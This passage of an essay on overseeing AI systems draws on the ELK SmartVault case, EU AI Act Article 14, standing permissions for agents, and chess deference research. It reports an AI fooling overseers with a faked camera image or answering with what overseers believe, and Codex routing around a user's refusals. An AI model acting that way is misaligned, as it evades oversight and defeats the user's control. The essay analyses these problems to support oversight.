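The stored response could mislead an overseer because it looked the same as a live one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical AI safety research, describes an extreme case of this problem. In its thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with a camera and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it searches for a sequence that leads to a picture people like, with the diamond safely on its stand.

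Some sequences of actions produce a camera image of the diamond because they keep the thief out, and others because somebody has put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. An overseer with a complete list of the actions in advance and a perfect forecast of the image would score 100% on any forward simulation test. But she wouldn't know what thousands of small movements of the machinery add up to, and the image is the same either way. If she thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of the diamond being gone, she should still think so after seeing the image. She has learned nothing about whether the diamond is still there, and the decision to let the AI go ahead depends entirely on that.

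The AI may well have worked out what happens to the diamond, since it had to model the vault to predict the picture. The report is about how to get the AI to reveal this. One could train a part of the AI to answer questions about the vault, using cases where people know the answers. But this part might learn to answer with its forecast of what a person watching the camera would believe. Those answers would match honest ones in every case that people can check, but differ when the camera is misleading, which is when the overseer needs the truth. Like the mentor who answered by forecasting the agent, an AI that answers by forecasting the overseer only tells the overseer what they already think.

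The SmartVault example is deliberately a worst case, in which the AI's plans could defeat any inspection that people know how to carry out, including opening the vault and looking. Most present-day software agents are far from that case. With the stored response, for example, anyone who looked could have found a record of where it came from. The SmartVault shows the problem people would face as inspections become less reliable, and that better forecasts of actions and images would not solve it.

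### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents usually fall outside this category.

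The article lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Forecasting the system's output is not one of them, though it would help with some.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How far forecasting helps |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | It gives her an expectation, so she notices departures from it, but not errors the system makes regularly |
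| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Hardly at all, and familiarity may strengthen the tendency |
| Interpret its output correctly | Little, because the output is already there |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Little, because this depends on whether the output is right and what follows from it |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Somewhat, when she must act before the next step |

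Understanding a system's limitations is the ability closest to forecasting, but it means knowing where the system goes wrong, as the workers who learned Marvin's weaknesses did. The fourth ability is deciding whether to defer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do these things at every decision point. They argue that approving an agent's action well requires judging it as an expert would while keeping track of a plan with many steps, and that long use of automation erodes the skills this takes. The habits that Salerno and colleagues describe give some support to the first claim, but their study didn't follow people over time, so it can't settle whether those skills erode.

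Article 14 does not yet apply. Its requirements were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

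### Forecasting before granting a standing permission

Forecasting matters more when the overseer wants to stop answering requests. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that people should also oversee the agent beforehand by setting rules, limits and conditions under which it must come back to them. They think this could satisfy Article 14. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, declining some requests, answering others and passing on whatever needs her attention.

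To write good rules, she has to think about what the agent would do without them. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits based on failures they had met or could imagine, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. A failure that nobody has imagined doesn't get a rule. Article 14's list is a poor guide to what she needs here, because most of it concerns an overseer who can still see the output and step in.

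She needs to forecast what the agent will do in unusual situations. Suppose that one message in 500 comes from a journalist asking about unpublished results. If she tests herself by forecasting how the agent handles 100 messages chosen at random, there is an 18% chance that the test includes such a message. She could forecast all 100 correctly and still not know whether the agent would reveal the results. A useful test would consist mostly of messages like the journalist's. For each one, she would say what the agent would do and what harm that could cause, as the overseer who excluded drafts from the office agent's permission could.

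She also needs to know what the agent does when a rule blocks it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests, and Codex then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. A rule against opening a password file does little if the agent will look for the password somewhere else, so Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

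How accurate these forecasts must be depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Suppose reviewing a request takes half a minute and would catch any harmful deletion. If restoring a deleted file from a backup takes five minutes, skipping the review saves time as long as fewer than one request in 10 would lead to such a deletion. If there is no backup and recreating the file takes ten hours, the limit is one in 1,200. An overseer can distinguish a rate of one in 10 from one in 1,000 after a few days' experience, but she can't establish that the rate is below one in 1,200 by watching a few hundred requests. She would do better to make a backup than to study the agent further.

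People who set rules for an agent in advance still need to judge its requests later. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Good forecasts might have helped participants decide when the agent should ask, but they would still have had to recognize the harmful action when the request came.

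## Chess and Go: deferring to a player whose moves one cannot forecast

A chess player who wants the best move often plays one that a program suggests and that she would never have considered. Most people would call that sensible. If they are right, an overseer can soundly defer to a system whose outputs she cannot forecast. Baer and colleagues' claim that forecasting is a minimal requirement would then not extend from explanations to overseers.

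### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

In his blog post *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. He can forecast either man's next move only by guessing the best move, so he makes the same forecast for both. A forward simulation test would give him no reason to back one over the other, yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. That belief has content because a draw or a loss would count against it.

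His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can forecast where the car will end up without being able to forecast any of the turns. To do so, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different neighborhood and made entirely different turns.

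Suppose a second driver chooses at random at every intersection, with the same probabilities the passenger would have assigned to the friend's turns. The passenger forecasts both drivers' turns equally badly, but only the friend is likely to reach the airport. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an unsigned explainer, makes the general point that someone can be equally uncertain about the next move in two cases and still expect very different results, depending on what they know about the process choosing the moves.

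Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much more intelligent than himself. The article describes how, as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

This changes how an overseer should interpret a surprise. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) recall that when the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, its 37th move in one game astonished both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won that game. A move that no professional expected would probably be a blunder if a beginner played it, but when a much stronger player does, the spectators have more likely missed something. The software practitioners who looked harder at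 unexpected requests were reacting sensibly, because they could often recognize their agents' mistakes. But a weak chess player who overrode a program whenever it surprised her would mostly replace good moves with bad ones.

Suppose a player forecasts a program's moves by asking herself what she would play, and is right in 50 positions out of 100, a poor simulation score. In the other 50, the program's move is better 48 times and hers is better twice. So when they disagree, the program's move is 96% likely to be better, and by the rule from the opening section she should accept it unless accepting a bad move does more than 24 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. She needs to know the 96% to decide, and she can't learn it from her forecasts.

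### Would perfect forecasts make one as strong?

In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Arbital concludes that people who write a program that plays better than any human cannot forecast its exact moves, at least "without machine aid".

Anyone with a copy of a chess program can forecast its moves by running it. By playing those moves, the person can do as well as the program but may understand no more chess than before. A player who has memorized the program's replies in one opening can also forecast them perfectly and play them herself, until her opponent does something she hasn't studied. To be as strong as the program, she would need a correct forecast in every position that could arise. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* notes that someone who memorized every possible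 game of chess could be certain of not losing to any player. Chess has too many possible games for anyone to do this, though many people have done it for tic-tac-toe.

Forecasting a chess program's moves well does not make someone nearly as strong as the program. Someone who forecasts 90% of its moves correctly has only about a 1.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 40) of forecasting every move in a 40-move game, if her errors are independent, and playing a single wrong forecast could lose her queen. Many chess moves are also easy to forecast. After a capture, for example, the opponent usually has to recapture, which even a novice can predict. High accuracy can therefore come mostly from positions where nobody needs advice.

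A player who could perfectly forecast a program's moves would not need to defer to it, because she could play those moves without asking. Like the technician who could predict every answer of the drug-safety AI, she would match the program's ability but also repeat its mistakes.

### Deference as letting someone else decide

Deference may rest on something other than forecasts of an expert's choices. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues propose that a person defers to an expert when, for any decision, she would rather have it made using the expert's opinions than her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

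Formally, the person has probabilities π over the ways the world might be. In each of these possible worlds, the expert also has probabilities, and the person may not know what they are. Faced with a set of options, she can pick one herself or follow a strategy *S*, which takes whichever option has the highest expected payoff according to the expert's probabilities, whatever those turn out to be. The payoffs are hers, and only the probabilities are the expert's. She defers if, for every set of options and every option *O* in it,

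*E*π(*S*) ≥ *E*π(*O*),

where *E*π is the expected value by her own lights.

Two of the paper's examples can be restated in terms of chess. A player must choose between two moves, one that wins and is worth +1 and one that loses and is worth −1. She thinks each is equally likely to be the winner. One adviser always favors the winning move, giving it a 90% chance of winning if it is the first move and 80% if it is the second. Another adviser always gives the winning move only a 20% chance. The player knows how each adviser assigns these chances.

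| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Player's chance of forecasting the recommended move | 50% | 50% |
| Value of choosing for herself | 0 | 0 |
| Value of letting the adviser choose | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a chess player must choose between two moves and has two advisers, one who almost always favors the better move and one who almost always favors the worse. She can forecast either adviser's opinion no better than a coin toss. She should let the first choose for her and never the second, though if she could hear the second's opinion before moving, she would do very well by playing the other move. The advisers differ only in how often they are right.

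Dorst and colleagues prove that deferring in this sense is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

*E*π(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

In other words, if she learned only that the expert's estimate of a quantity was at least *t*, her own estimate would then be at least *t*. The quantity might be the number of points a move will earn, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. If she learned only that the expert expected at least 0.8 points from the move, she would then expect at least 0.8 too.

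To let an expert decide, a person has to trust the expert's estimates of payoffs as well as the expert's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one of the paper's examples, a person trusts the expert about every yes-or-no question, and even about questions of the form "if this is true, how likely is that?". She considers a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three possibilities is true. She gives these probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so the bet is worth −0.26 to her. But the expert will favor taking it, whatever the expert's opinions turn out to be, so by her own estimates she should not let the expert decide.

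Total Trust does not require her to know the expert's opinion in advance, and in this model she benefits from deferring only if she does not know it. Suppose she is certain that the expert's estimate of *X* is exactly *t*. Total Trust then requires her own estimate to be at least *t*, and the same condition applied to −*X* requires it to be at most *t*, so her estimate must also be *t*. If she knows all of the expert's estimates, she therefore already agrees with the expert about everything and would make equally good choices herself.

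The theorem has two limits that matter for chess. It describes what a person should do given her beliefs about the expert, which may be wrong. Someone who mistakes the second adviser for the first will hand over the decision and lose. The theorem also covers deference on all questions, whereas a chess program is an expert only on chess. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence also holds for a limited set of questions, but they proved only one direction, that a person who prefers to let the expert decide must have Total Trust. They did prove that, for any single quantity, Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure.

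A later blog post based on the paper, *local trust*, gives an example about rain. Alice, a forecaster, is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confident of rain. You think she is slightly overconfident, so if she said 75%, you would put the chance at 70%. You should still let her decide whether to bet on rain if the alternative is to decide now, without hearing her forecast. Letting her decide is like granting a standing permission. If you can hear her forecast first, you do better still by correcting it and deciding for yourself. In either case, you don't need to be able to predict that she will say 75%, but it is very useful to know that rain follows about 70% of the time when she does.

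### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

People may be right to defer to a stronger player even if they can't forecast its moves, but they can also try to learn from it. Schut and colleagues tested whether top grandmasters could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns, which they call concepts, that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI and that involved information absent from human games, then picked chess positions to illustrate each one. In the first phase, four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, said what they would play in each position. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations for the same positions. In the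 third, they got new positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers marked an answer correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player studied three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each phase, so the percentages imply that three players saw 12 positions per phase and the fourth saw 16. Together they matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 positions before seeing its answers and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, the fourth by only one position, but with so few positions and no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's answers, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning the concepts. The later positions may have been easier, and the players may have noticed that AlphaZero's answers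 tended to be quiet or odd-looking moves and started looking for those.

The score is a simulation score, although the grandmasters were trying to find good moves rather than to forecast a program. Normally a person can match an AI by knowing the right answer or by knowing the AI, but here a grandmaster could also match it by having learned its idea. The players' comments help to distinguish these explanations.

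In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Black's pawn is now on h6, which exposes Black's king. In one continuation, this allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses without the pawn on h6. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it provoked. The grandmaster had matched AlphaZero on none of the four positions for this concept before, and matched it on two of four afterwards.

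Another grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move without seeing the full idea behind it. White was a pawn down, and both the grandmaster and AlphaZero advanced a pawn to g4. But AlphaZero's plan was to bring the queen to g2 behind a slow advance of the pawns, which the grandmaster said "didn't occur to me". In a later position for the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because it seemed to let Black stay a pawn ahead. AlphaZero's evaluation gave that pawn less weight than the bad placement of Black's rook. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster hadn't learned the concept, even though the first answer had counted as correct.

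A mismatch can also mislead, because a player may understand AlphaZero's idea and still choose a different move. In the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues suspect that players fell back on familiar strategies even when they had learned the new one. A better test of whether a player has grasped an idea might be how well she plays on from the position against a strong opponent. The researchers propose something similar for the learning phase, where players would try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replied.

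Some of the best players in the world matched AlphaZero on only a quarter of these positions before seeing its answers. The rate on ordinary positions would be much higher, because the researchers had selected positions meant to go beyond what humans know. The players would still have been right to take AlphaZero's advice on most of the positions they missed, and they often recognized the strength of a move once they saw what followed from it. One called AlphaZero's solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Their praise may partly reflect AlphaZero's reputation, since they knew whose moves they were looking at. But recognizing a good move is generally easier than finding it, and an overseer who sees both the move and the reasons for it can sometimes check a move she could not have forecast.

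The best move for AlphaZero can be a bad choice for a human who has to continue the game. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero assumes perfect play on both sides and does not avoid long or complicated games, while humans often choose simpler positions in which they are less likely to make a mistake. Suppose AlphaZero's move wins 90% of the time if AlphaZero continues the game but only 50% of the time if a grandmaster does, and a simpler move gives the grandmaster a 70% chance. She should let AlphaZero play the whole game if she can, but if she can ask it for only one move, she should play the simpler one.

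### What a track record can support

A reader replied to Yudkowsky's post that there was nothing mysterious in Kasparov's case. Kasparov has beaten nearly everyone, the reader argued, so we can predict that he will beat Mr. G, just as we can predict the temperature of a room with a working thermostat without knowing when the heating will come on.

Chess makes records like this unusually informative. Both players know what counts as winning, the result is visible within hours, and there are thousands of games to count. The Elo rating system turns them into a number. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the formula gives the stronger player an expected share of the points of

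1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. At a difference of 400 points, that is about 91%. The calculation uses only past results, so an overseer deciding whether to let a program play for her could rely on it without having seen any of the program's moves.

A track record is evidence only about the kind of situation that produced it. Schut and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to positions altered to mislead it. AlphaZero's record against ordinary players is a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent who can find such positions. A track record also does not carry over to other subjects. *local trust* gives the example of the National Weather Service, which deserves deference about rain but not about stock prices.

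A player's aim matters as much as his skill. Yudkowsky could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov wanted to win. If someone had bribed Kasparov to lose, his skill would have made the loss more certain, and an amateur watching would probably not have noticed, since a strong player can make deliberate errors look like honest mistakes. The friend driving to the airport could likewise use his knowledge of the city to make his passenger miss the flight.

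Dorst and colleagues' model leaves this problem out, because it combines the expert's probabilities with the payoffs of the person who defers, while real experts may choose according to their own payoffs. Suppose a financial adviser always knows which of two funds will do better but earns a commission on only one of them, and always recommends that one. Her client could rightly trust her beliefs and still gain nothing by letting her choose. Forecasting helps him a little here, because if he notices that he can always predict her recommendation, whatever is happening in the markets, he can infer that it doesn't depend on which fund is better.

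He would find out anyway if he compared the two funds' returns after a few years. A chess player can make such a comparison every evening. The comparison is harder if the results take decades to appear, and impossible if the adviser also writes the only reports on how the funds are doing. Her record would then look good whether or not her choices were, just as the SmartVault's camera could still show the diamond after it was stolen.

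An AI can also cause harm that its record doesn't measure. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* warns that people could predict that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would achieve them, but not its particular actions or the damage these would do along the way. Chess avoids this problem because its rules limit what a move can affect, so a program that sacrifices its queen and wins does its owner no harm. An agent that deletes a folder while finishing a task may destroy something its owner needed, and its record of finished tasks wouldn't show the loss unless somebody had thought to check for it.
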